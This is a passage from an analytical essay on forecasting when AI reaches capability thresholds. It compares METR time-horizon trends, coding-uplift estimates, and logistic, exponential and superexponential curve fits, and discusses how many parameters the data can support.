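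A threshold can also get nearer because a forecaster lowers it, even if no new AI model beats the trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

A simple exponential shows how much each change can matter. If Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, or about 2.4 hours, then three work-years were 11.3 doublings away, which would take 62 months at 5.5 months per doubling. The faster doubling time alone reduces this to 45 months, the lower threshold alone to 53, and both together to 39. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because his model includes more than a constant doubling time. In the simple calculation, about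 a third of the change comes from redefining the threshold, and more points on METR's curve could not have shown whether the new definition was right.

The choice of tasks causes a similar problem. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), estimated that the 50% horizon on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. An AI can write its own tests for such tasks and keep fixing its work until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt thought the horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

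Greenblatt's figures, applied to the 12-hour estimate, give a horizon of 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the companies' own tasks. The horizon has then already passed the one-month threshold of 167 hours for the first kind of work but is about five doublings short of it for the second, so a forecaster who says the threshold is near has to specify the kind of work.

Greenblatt thought that the gap between METR's suite and the companies' tasks was not growing quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with newer data from OpenAI, where the 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's curve would suggest. A forecaster can account for a constant factor between the two kinds of task by adding a doubling or two to the remaining distance. But if the gap keeps widening,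 progress towards a threshold on METR's curve overstates progress towards automating the companies' real work.

Some doublings are harder than others, but the unusually easy ones Fithian found lie between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. This gives some support for counting doublings from 12 hours to a month, but little evidence about tasks that would take a person 125 years.

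### Measuring the distance in coding uplift

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved most of its weight from time horizons to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. The group gave two reasons. It was unclear which finite time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. People also disagreed strongly about whether the horizon would grow superexponentially, which could change the forecast enormously.

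Thomas Kwa had made the second complaint that February, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters, one of which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. He found that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and that even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower intervals.

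The group's simple version of the uplift model has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's central estimates are:

- AI currently makes engineers at the leading companies 2 times as fast.
- The quantity uplift minus one doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kwa's model gives a more exact reason. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest, the work is finished 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Uplift minus one is then f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to unautomated work. An uplift of 2 means AI does half the work, and an uplift of 20 means it does 95%. If the ratio doubles at regular intervals, f follows a logistic curve, rising quickly through the middle and then approaching 100%.

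The time to the threshold is

5 × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

which leads from mid-2026 to about spring 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 21 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today | 33 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |

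The required uplift of 32 is the median in the group's full model. Using it instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months, whereas the range of required time horizons in 2025 changed it by more than five years. The change of curve is clearly an improvement in this respect.

The estimate of current uplift is now the weak point. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average estimate was 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between these, and he also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

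METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that a naive extrapolation from this finding puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The figure measures the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power and the choice of experiments as well as coding speed, so the uplift for coding alone could well be above 2.

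The growth rate is based on even less evidence, mainly two surveys of Anthropic staff about seven months apart, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

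Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they overestimate by the same factor each time, the doubling time is still correct. But the earlier survey's figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later survey's is a geometric mean. Part of the apparent growth may therefore reflect who answered and how the company averaged the answers.

Kwa's model allows a wider range of growth rates. It covers all of AI research, not only coding, and assumes that automation approaches but never reaches 100%. Its starting assumptions imply that the ratio of automated to unautomated work doubles every 5 to 14 months. At a 14-month doubling time, the 21-month forecast becomes nearly five years. That is still a much narrower range than 2028 to 2049, so Kwa seems to be right that uplift gives tighter forecasts, if automation follows a logistic curve.

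The AI Futures Project has in effect given up a trend with a long record for one that has a clearer threshold but hardly any record. METR's horizons go back to 2019, while the two surveys span seven months. Kokotajlo anticipated this problem in December 2025, when he wrote that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if only there had been a good study every six months for the past few years.

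The coding uplift forecast reaches 21 months ahead from a seven-month record, a ratio of 3, which is above Farmer and Lafond's break-even ratio of 2.4. If shocks to uplift accumulate as they do in technology costs, this forecast is an exception to the rule that nearness is worth more, and another month of good data would improve it more than being a month closer to the threshold.

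## Whether early data can show that a curve will level off

The comparison of more data with a nearer threshold has so far assumed a steady growth rate. A common objection to AI forecasts is that growth will slow, because nothing grows exponentially for ever. What looks like an exponential may be the first half of a logistic curve, which levels off as it nears a ceiling. A forecaster who extends the exponential would then predict that AI will reach the threshold earlier than it does, or predict a date for a threshold that AI never reaches.

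Early data contain very little information about where growth will level off. Growth has to end somewhere, but knowing that only helps a forecaster who can also estimate where.

### How a ceiling hides in the data

A logistic curve over time has the form

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when y is half of L. The midpoint is also the *inflection point*, where the gain per year stops rising and starts to fall. Long before it, the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

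y/E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

A logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in horizon estimates that are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

The table shows when the shortfall becomes visible. It assumes an initial doubling time of seven months and a standard error of half a doubling per measurement, or a 95% range of a factor of two in each direction. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the logistic curve from one measurement that lands exactly on that curve.

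| Share of ceiling reached | Time from midpoint | Shortfall in doublings | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 months before | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 22 months before | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 11 months before | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 50% | at the midpoint | 1 | 7 |
| 75% | 11 months after | 2 | about 3,000 |

A forecaster who started at even odds would need about 50 independent measurements at 10% of the ceiling to reach odds of 10 to 1 for the logistic curve, but only about seven at 25% and two at the midpoint. A year with twenty releases could therefore reveal a slowdown somewhat early, though probably not much more than a year early.

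Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the forecaster already knows the matching exponential. The forecaster has to fit it to the same points, and a slightly slower exponential accounts for much of the early shortfall. If shocks accumulate, several negative shocks in a row can also look like the start of a plateau.

The slowdown need not be logistic, either. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and then slow down. Two such curves can be identical until the lower one starts to slow, even if their ceilings differ by a factor of ten, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to those measurements would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the choice of formula.

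These fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted midpoint is biased towards the date of the forecast. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the estimated ceiling comes out at about twice the current level. True ceilings are often far higher, so they recommend treating the estimate as a lower bound. Their main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak for decades while production rose.

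### What epidemics show about turning points

Epidemics should be easier to forecast than AI capabilities, because health authorities publish daily counts and scientists understand why the growth stops. Yet Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point while the epidemic is still spreading.

One study fitted a model of the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, allowing for people moving in and out of lockdown, to data up to 29 March 2020. The curve was already bending, but only 26% of the parameter values that fitted the data led to a peak. The rest led to continued growth at a slower rate. The actual peak came around 18 April, though the forecast was not necessarily wrong, since Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March. The forecast shows that a bend in the curve can be a change to slower exponential growth instead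 of the approach to a ceiling.

Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated data that had no errors or gaps, and the range of possible futures still widened quickly. Adding more days of data sometimes made the forecast less certain. Even three weeks after the real peak, the estimated end of the epidemic still spanned about three months.

Estimates of an epidemic's final size improve near the turning point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that the estimates settled once the data went slightly past it. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found much the same for the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where the method could identify turning points five to ten days after they happened. For the second wave, data up to 25 May, a day after the turning point, gave an estimated final total of 223 cases (interval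 200 to 247). By 6 June the estimate was 249 (247 to 250). However, the first wave had also levelled off before cases rose again.

So both the formula and the epidemics suggest that extra data points don't help much in estimating the ceiling until around the curve's midpoint. Before that, they mostly improve the estimate of the initial growth rate.

### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's horizons had already passed the midpoint of a logistic curve. The logistic curve that best fitted their 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR's original study had put the inflection point of such a curve far in the future.

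The logistic curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, this means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted it to minimise this error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters instead of two, and they test both curves on the data used to fit them.

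A curve fitted by minimizing squared errors in minutes depends almost entirely on the models released since late 2024, and hardly at all on the first five years of the record. If the curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds, it is wrong by a factor of 30, but this adds only about 1 to the sum of squared errors. A miss of 30% on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 1,700. METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which is a good reason to fit the logarithms of the horizons instead.

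A more basic problem with a single logistic curve is that its growth rate on a logarithmic scale, k(1 − y/L), can only fall, while growth in METR's record has sped up.

Ge and colleagues have a second model that can explain this. It divides an AI model's capability into a base part and a reasoning part. The base part comes mostly from larger models and more data. The reasoning part comes from training models to work through a problem in steps, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. The two parts multiply:

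horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, the last factor is 1. Overall growth can speed up when reasoning is introduced, even though growth in the base part is already slowing. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

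This is a reasonable account of how the trend might have worked, but the evidence for it is thin. At most seven of the 15 models use reasoning, so the date of the second inflection point rests on very few observations. The paper reports a mean squared error of 204 when both parts are logistic and 2,875 when both are exponential, but this difference is weaker evidence against exponential growth than it seems. The version with two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a special case (with γ₂ at zero), and METR's curve has an error of only 340. The error of 2,875 therefore comes mostly from fitting the two-part models to success rates on tasks and then scoring them on horizons.

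One of the two models also puts the decisive slowdown in June 2025, and the other puts it in June 2026. The second model assumes the plateau from the start, since it includes no third technology that could take over from reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says that the goal is not a rigorous forecast.

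### The models that came next

The simple logistic curve is at half its ceiling on its inflection date, so the ceiling can be estimated from the models released around then. The fitted date falls between the releases of o3 (April 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025). tdo's post on GPT-5 gives these models horizons of 92 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be around twice that, or 3 to 3.7 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above this, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had published that result on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the preprint, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier. The measurement was too imprecise to settle whether the curve was leveling off. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours.

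METR's January 2026 revision of its test raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair comparison has to raise the ceiling by as much, to at most 5.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is still twice that. METR found that counting only the private tasks would lower it to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is also above the ceiling. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, just below the adjusted ceiling, so this one measurement doesn't quite rule the ceiling out. But in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR would have had little need for that warning if horizons were levelling off below six hours.

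The simple logistic forecast therefore failed quickly. But METR's long-run exponential was also far too low for Claude Opus 4.6, so the result is stronger evidence for faster growth than for the curve that the paper disputed.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast matched METR's exponential until July 2026, by which time METR's old tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. METR's November update used harder tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, although the models did worse on work that needs judgment. In one test, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, however, points to the slower growth on OpenAI's internal work between June and October. None of this looks like a general plateau since July, but the new tasks differ too much from the old ones to test the forecast directly.

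### What unbroken growth can guarantee

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign that exponential growth is slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The second reason is correct, and the disagreement over the inflection date illustrates it. The first is weaker than it sounds, because the lack of a slowdown shows only that any ceiling is not close. Jonas Moss makes a similar point in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, where four curves fit METR's data equally well and one of them levels off.

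Fortunately, a forecaster doesn't need to know the ceiling exactly. If the threshold is a fraction f of the ceiling, the logistic curve reaches it later than the matching exponential by

log₂(1 / (1 − f)) doublings

For the one-month threshold of 167 hours and a seven-month doubling time, a ceiling of 2,000 hours delays the crossing by less than a month. A ceiling of 334 hours delays it by seven months, and a ceiling of 200 hours by about 18 months. If the ceiling is below 167 hours, the curve never reaches the threshold. The chance that the ceiling is less than about twice the threshold is therefore what matters.

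If a slowdown becomes visible about halfway to the ceiling, then unbroken growth up to 12 hours suggests a ceiling of at least about 24 hours. A forecast that the trend will reach a threshold one doubling away is therefore fairly safe. The same growth is little help in forecasting the one-month threshold, which was 3.8 doublings away from Claude Opus 4.6.

The lowest plausible ceiling rises with the horizon. Twenty more models at 12 hours would make that lower limit more certain but barely raise it, whereas one reliable measurement at 50 hours would raise it fourfold. So for this kind of error, new data help mainly because they come from closer to the threshold.

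### Slowdowns that forecasters announced too early

Scott Alexander responded to the Pennsylvania paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects that forecasters keep expecting this to happen at the moment they do their analysis.

Alexander's best example is solar power. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra compares the actual growth of solar with successive forecasts from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the forecasters saw a record amount of new solar capacity and expected additions to level off or fall slightly. Each time, solar kept growing at about the same rate. Alexander describes a similar pattern in the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that the decline would soon slow.

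These examples show that the mistake is common, but not how common, because he chose them because they failed. Some trends did level off. The essay mentions the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year. Spain's first wave of COVID-19 peaked within three weeks of a forecast that gave a peak only a 26% chance. A forecaster who always bet on the trend continuing would eventually have been wrong about each of these.

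Ge and colleagues think AI progress consists of successive technologies that each level off, and Alexander describes the airspeed record in the same way. They agree that growth continues as long as a new technology arrives before the old one levels off. In aircraft, the next technology never came, partly because nobody wanted to pay for it. The two sides disagree about whether another AI technology will follow reasoning in time, and the curve so far can't show that.

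When a slowdown fails to arrive by its predicted date, the exponential becomes more likely to continue, but only because the nearest ceiling has become less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks four cases are equally likely: a ceiling of 4 hours, of 40, of 400, or none that matters. The 12-hour measurement makes the first very unlikely and leaves roughly a third on each of the others, so the chance of reaching 167 hours rises from 50% to about 67%. A ceiling of 400 hours is still as likely as no ceiling.

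The many failed predictions from logistic fits are a reason to ignore the next such fit, but they are hardly evidence that the slowdown is far away. If these fits tend to put the midpoint near the present, they will be wrong every year until the slowdown comes and then be right.

Alexander suggests that people who don't know what drives a trend default to Lindy's law, under which a trend should last about as long again as it already has. In practice this is the same as Sevilla and Erdil's rule, and it gives the same 22% chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years.

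Applying the same reasoning to the curve's level instead of its age gives a very different answer. Sandberg and colleagues mention a prior under which the ceiling has a 50% chance of being more than twice the current level, a 10% chance of being more than ten times it, and so on. Under that prior, a trend now at 12 hours would have only a 7% chance of ever reaching 167 hours, whereas Lindy's law gives it about a 76% chance of lasting the 27 months needed to get there at the seven-month doubling time.

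Alexander's choice to base the rule on time rather than level seems better. Applied to GPT-2's two-second time horizon in 2019, the rule based on level would have given a chance of about 1 in 21,600 of ever reaching 12 hours. People study METR's curve partly because it grew so much, which biases the comparison. But the rule based on level will badly underestimate any quantity that grows exponentially for long, and the rule based on time doesn't have this problem.

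Both rules are for people who know nothing about the cause of the growth. Alexander agrees with Sandberg and colleagues that it is better to know the cause, which for AI means looking at computing power, data and research methods. METR did some of this during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the evaluation, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion. Still, 12 months is 1.7 doublings at the seven-month rate and 2.8 at the 131-day rate, so the finding covers a longer period than the one doubling that unbroken growth supports.

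## Whether early data can show that growth will speed up

A hidden ceiling on time horizons would make the dates in an exponential forecast too early. Some forecasters worry more that the dates would be too late, because they expect growth to be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Their main argument doesn't come from METR's measurements, and the measurements so far can neither confirm nor refute it.

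### Why the curve might have to steepen

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues noted in METR's original study that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have such a horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if someone builds this AI on a particular date, growth must have become faster than exponential by then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, gives this as its reason for preferring a superexponential curve. Thomas Kwa called it a good argument in his January 2026 note for METR.

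The AI Futures Project also argues that going from one-month projects to two-month projects may be easier for an AI than going from one day to two, because both of the longer projects require a programmer to plan, divide up the work and notice mistakes. In its 2025 forecast, the group guessed that going from a week to a year was about half as hard as going from an hour to a week.

The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), doubted this. An amateur can often complete a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually takes someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

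Neither argument for steepening says when it will start. An infinite horizon in 2040 is compatible with a perfect exponential until 2039.

### Whether better than human means infinite

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI can be superhuman with a finite horizon. Someone who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on software engineering does ten years of it, so an AI that succeeded on 80% of ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and exponential growth can reach that horizon. The commenter added that chess programs have long been better than any grandmaster without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles.

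The group replied with a toy model. Draw one line for how much a person achieves in a given time and another for how much an AI achieves. The AI's line starts higher because it knows more, but the person's line rises faster because people are better at making steady progress. The AI's horizon is where the lines cross:

t* = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

Here a₀ and h₀ are what the AI and the person can do immediately, and a and h are how fast each makes progress after that. As a approaches h, the crossing point goes to infinity, even though the AI's abilities stay finite. If the AI closes the gap between a and h at a constant rate over four years, its horizon doubles after two years, again after one more year, and again after another six months.

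The physicist answered that neither line should be straight, because extra time helps less and less and performance eventually hits a ceiling. That is probably true, but two logarithmic curves also cross at a point that moves off to infinity as the lower slope approaches the higher one.

The bigger problem is that METR measures the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, not the length at which these lines cross. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fitted a curve to the results of METR's human testers and got a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks and 3% on one-month tasks. An AI exactly as reliable as these testers would therefore have a finite 50% horizon. An AI's horizon would be infinite only if its success rate stayed above 50% however long the task.

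The essay therefore proposes a different horizon, the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the testers. GPT-5's was 4.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours on METR's definition. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and it becomes infinite once an AI's success rate falls no faster than the testers' as tasks get longer. On a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date, the horizon would become infinite in September 2026.

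The speed-up seems to have come sooner than expected, and without the expected consequences. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a horizon equal to about 3.7 million work-years. Yet Claude was not an Automated Coder, and a commenter concluded that either the model used to calculate the horizon or its parameters must be wrong. One likely reason for the mismatch is that METR's testers had little incentive to persist with long tasks, which made them easy to beat.

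The argument from infinity is therefore good for a horizon that compares AI with people, but much weaker for the one METR reports. In its 2025 forecast, the AI Futures Project conceded that infinite horizons might never occur on METR's definition, but wrote that extremely long ones would still lend some support to a superexponential curve.

### Four curves through the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss used a method from educational testing to examine what the measurements themselves can show. A student's percentage score on an exam depends on which questions the examiner chose. An item-response model corrects for this by estimating an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two.

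In Moss's version, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and the model adds a random amount for each task because tasks of the same length can differ greatly. METR estimates each AI model's horizon separately, then fits a line through the horizons. Moss estimated everything together and assumed that ability follows some curve over time, which made it easy to swap one curve for another.

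The four curves were linear (exponential growth in the horizon), quadratic (growth that keeps speeding up), a power law (which can bend either way) and a saturating curve that levels off. Moss compared them on how well they predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. Their forecasts for a 50% horizon differed far more:

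| Curve | One month of work: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years of work: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
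| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves reach the nearer threshold 10 months apart and the farther one 31 months apart. Each interval is calculated on the assumption that its own curve is correct. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow even under that assumption, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact.

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, where the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The posterior for that date (the probabilities after accounting for the data) hardly differed from the prior.

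As a rough calculation, suppose the horizon is inversely proportional to some power of the time left until the singularity, and that it doubles every 4.3 months on average over a two-year record. If the singularity comes five years after the record ends, the curve dips 0.23 doublings below a straight line in the middle of the record. If it comes 20 years after, the dip is 0.07 doublings. The two curves differ by at most about 0.17 doublings, or 12%, while METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two. A measurement in the middle of the record, with a standard error of half a doubling, would give a likelihood ratio between them of only about 1.06. The singularity date a forecaster gets from such a fit therefore mostly reflects the date they assumed.

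An earlier post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, claimed in 2025 that the data favoured a singularity. It fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared errors in the horizons. Ge and colleagues later did much the same with their logistic curve. Another LessWrong user, gjm, fitted the hyperbola and the exponential the same way and found that the exponential did better, and the post's author accepted the correction.

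*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared an exponential fit with a hyperbolic one, penalizing the hyperbola for its extra parameter. For METR's 50% horizon, the weights were nearly even, at 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. For the horizon relative to humans, they were 0.01 and 0.99. According to the essay, these results depend heavily on which early models the fit includes.

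Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. An AI Futures Project forecaster replied that they mostly agreed with him about the evidence from past data. The forecaster wrote that the group's case was conceptual and that the data didn't distinguish much between the two hypotheses. So the two sides differ mainly on how much to trust the argument about long-project skills.

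### What the oldest models add

Moss's main analysis left out METR's oldest measurements. Kwa pointed out in a comment that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the four curves would probably fit the early trend badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole period best.

If so, a longer record would have helped to choose a curve. But when Moss refitted the curves to all the data, the scores differed by only about three points. The older models also added a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

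Growth in time horizons has almost certainly sped up. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, GPT-4o about nine minutes in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. A pure exponential through the first and last gives GPT-4o a horizon of nearly an hour, more than six times the actual figure. METR's doubling times of 196 days for the full record and 131 days since 2023 also suggest a speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes their 95% intervals as 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, which just fail to overlap.

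The data don't show whether growth will keep speeding up. A curve on which each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, drawn through GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gives GPT-4o 16 minutes, which is within the usual measurement error. So does a single break in 2024, with steady exponential growth before and after it. Both explanations fit the past, but after February 2026 they diverge:

| Explanation | Reaches one month of work | Reaches 125 years of work |
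|---|---|---|
| Every doubling 8% faster | December 2026 | spring 2028 |
| One break in 2024 | early 2027 | early 2030 |

These dates are rough because they rest on three uncertain points. But they show how a forecaster can be right that growth has sped up and still have no good reason to expect it to speed up further.

Measuring capability by task length can also bend the trend. A model that improves steadily will move unusually fast through the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that doubling a task's length adds relatively little difficulty. The AI Futures Project's argument about skills amounts to claiming that there is another such stretch among tasks that take weeks or months, but METR's longest tasks take only about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length at the rate seen so far, and it could rise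 more slowly or more quickly.

### One parameter and two decades

The AI Futures Project expresses the steepening as one number, which it calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − d) months. AI 2027's forecast used a first doubling time T of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months.

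titotal's main objection was to this property. The starting horizon doesn't appear in T/(1 − d), and neither does the threshold. An AI with a horizon of a nanosecond in 2025 would still reach a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. If we count back with d at 0.9, the first doubling would take 16 years and the singularity would be more than 160 years away. But the reply doesn't help to choose d, and titotal pointed out that the original forecast gave no range for it.

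The choice hardly matters for a near threshold and matters enormously for a distant one. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling of 131 days:

| d | Months to one month of work | Months to 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 34 |
| 0.92 | 15 | 38 |
| 1 (exponential) | 16 | 62 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 126 |

The full AI Futures Model applies d to the computing power and better algorithms that each doubling requires, not directly to months, and includes AI's own contribution to research. Its forecasts are still sensitive to d. Kwa moved the first Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050 by changing it. One of the model's authors answered that a pure exponential gave 2035 with their own settings, but put little weight on that date because it also depends on other subjective choices, such as the horizon an Automated Coder needs. The range from 2028 to 2035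 is narrower, but those seven years still depend on a number that forecasters have to choose largely by intuition. The group's later central estimate for d was 0.92.

### How many parameters the record can support

titotal illustrated the difficulty with two curves fitted to METR's 80% horizons. Both were superexponential, both had three parameters, and their fits were almost equally good. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. The record had only 11 models, whereas titotal counted six parameters in a simplified version of the AI 2027 curve, nine in the full version and about 14 in the group's preferred method.

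The forecasters agreed that many different curves fit the data and that recent measurements were not strong evidence for a superexponential curve. But because of the conceptual arguments, they thought they should have given it more than their original 45% weight. titotal had also run the model backwards and found that its superexponential curve did not match past horizons. The forecasters traced this largely to a bug. Fixing it made the superexponential curve fit better and the exponential one fit worse, though they admitted that the superexponential curve's good fit was partly luck.

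It's possible to estimate what one extra parameter costs. In the earlier example of 12 models over six years, each typically 0.6 doublings off the trend, a straight line had a standard error of about 0.75 doublings 52 months after the end of the record. Now let the line bend, by adding a term ct² to the logarithm of the horizon. If errors are independent, the standard error of c is about

σ√180 / (S²√n)

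for n evenly spaced models over S years, or 0.065 doublings per year squared in this example. That raises the standard error of the forecast from 0.75 doublings to about 3.4, which is a factor of ten in the horizon. So the record supports two parameters well and a third one badly.

Because of the S² in the formula, a longer record improves the estimate of the bend more than the estimate of the slope. One more year of data, with only two new models, reduces the error in c by about a third. However, the calculation assumes that the same smooth curve has applied throughout, and the kink in METR's data makes that doubtful.

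By this standard, the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters would be far too many if they were all estimated from METR's curve. But the group takes some from other data and sets others by judgement, and it says that five of the 33 have most of the influence. Parameters set by judgement don't have to be estimated from the data, but the forecast is then only as good as the judgement, and more points on METR's curve will do little to correct errors in that judgement.

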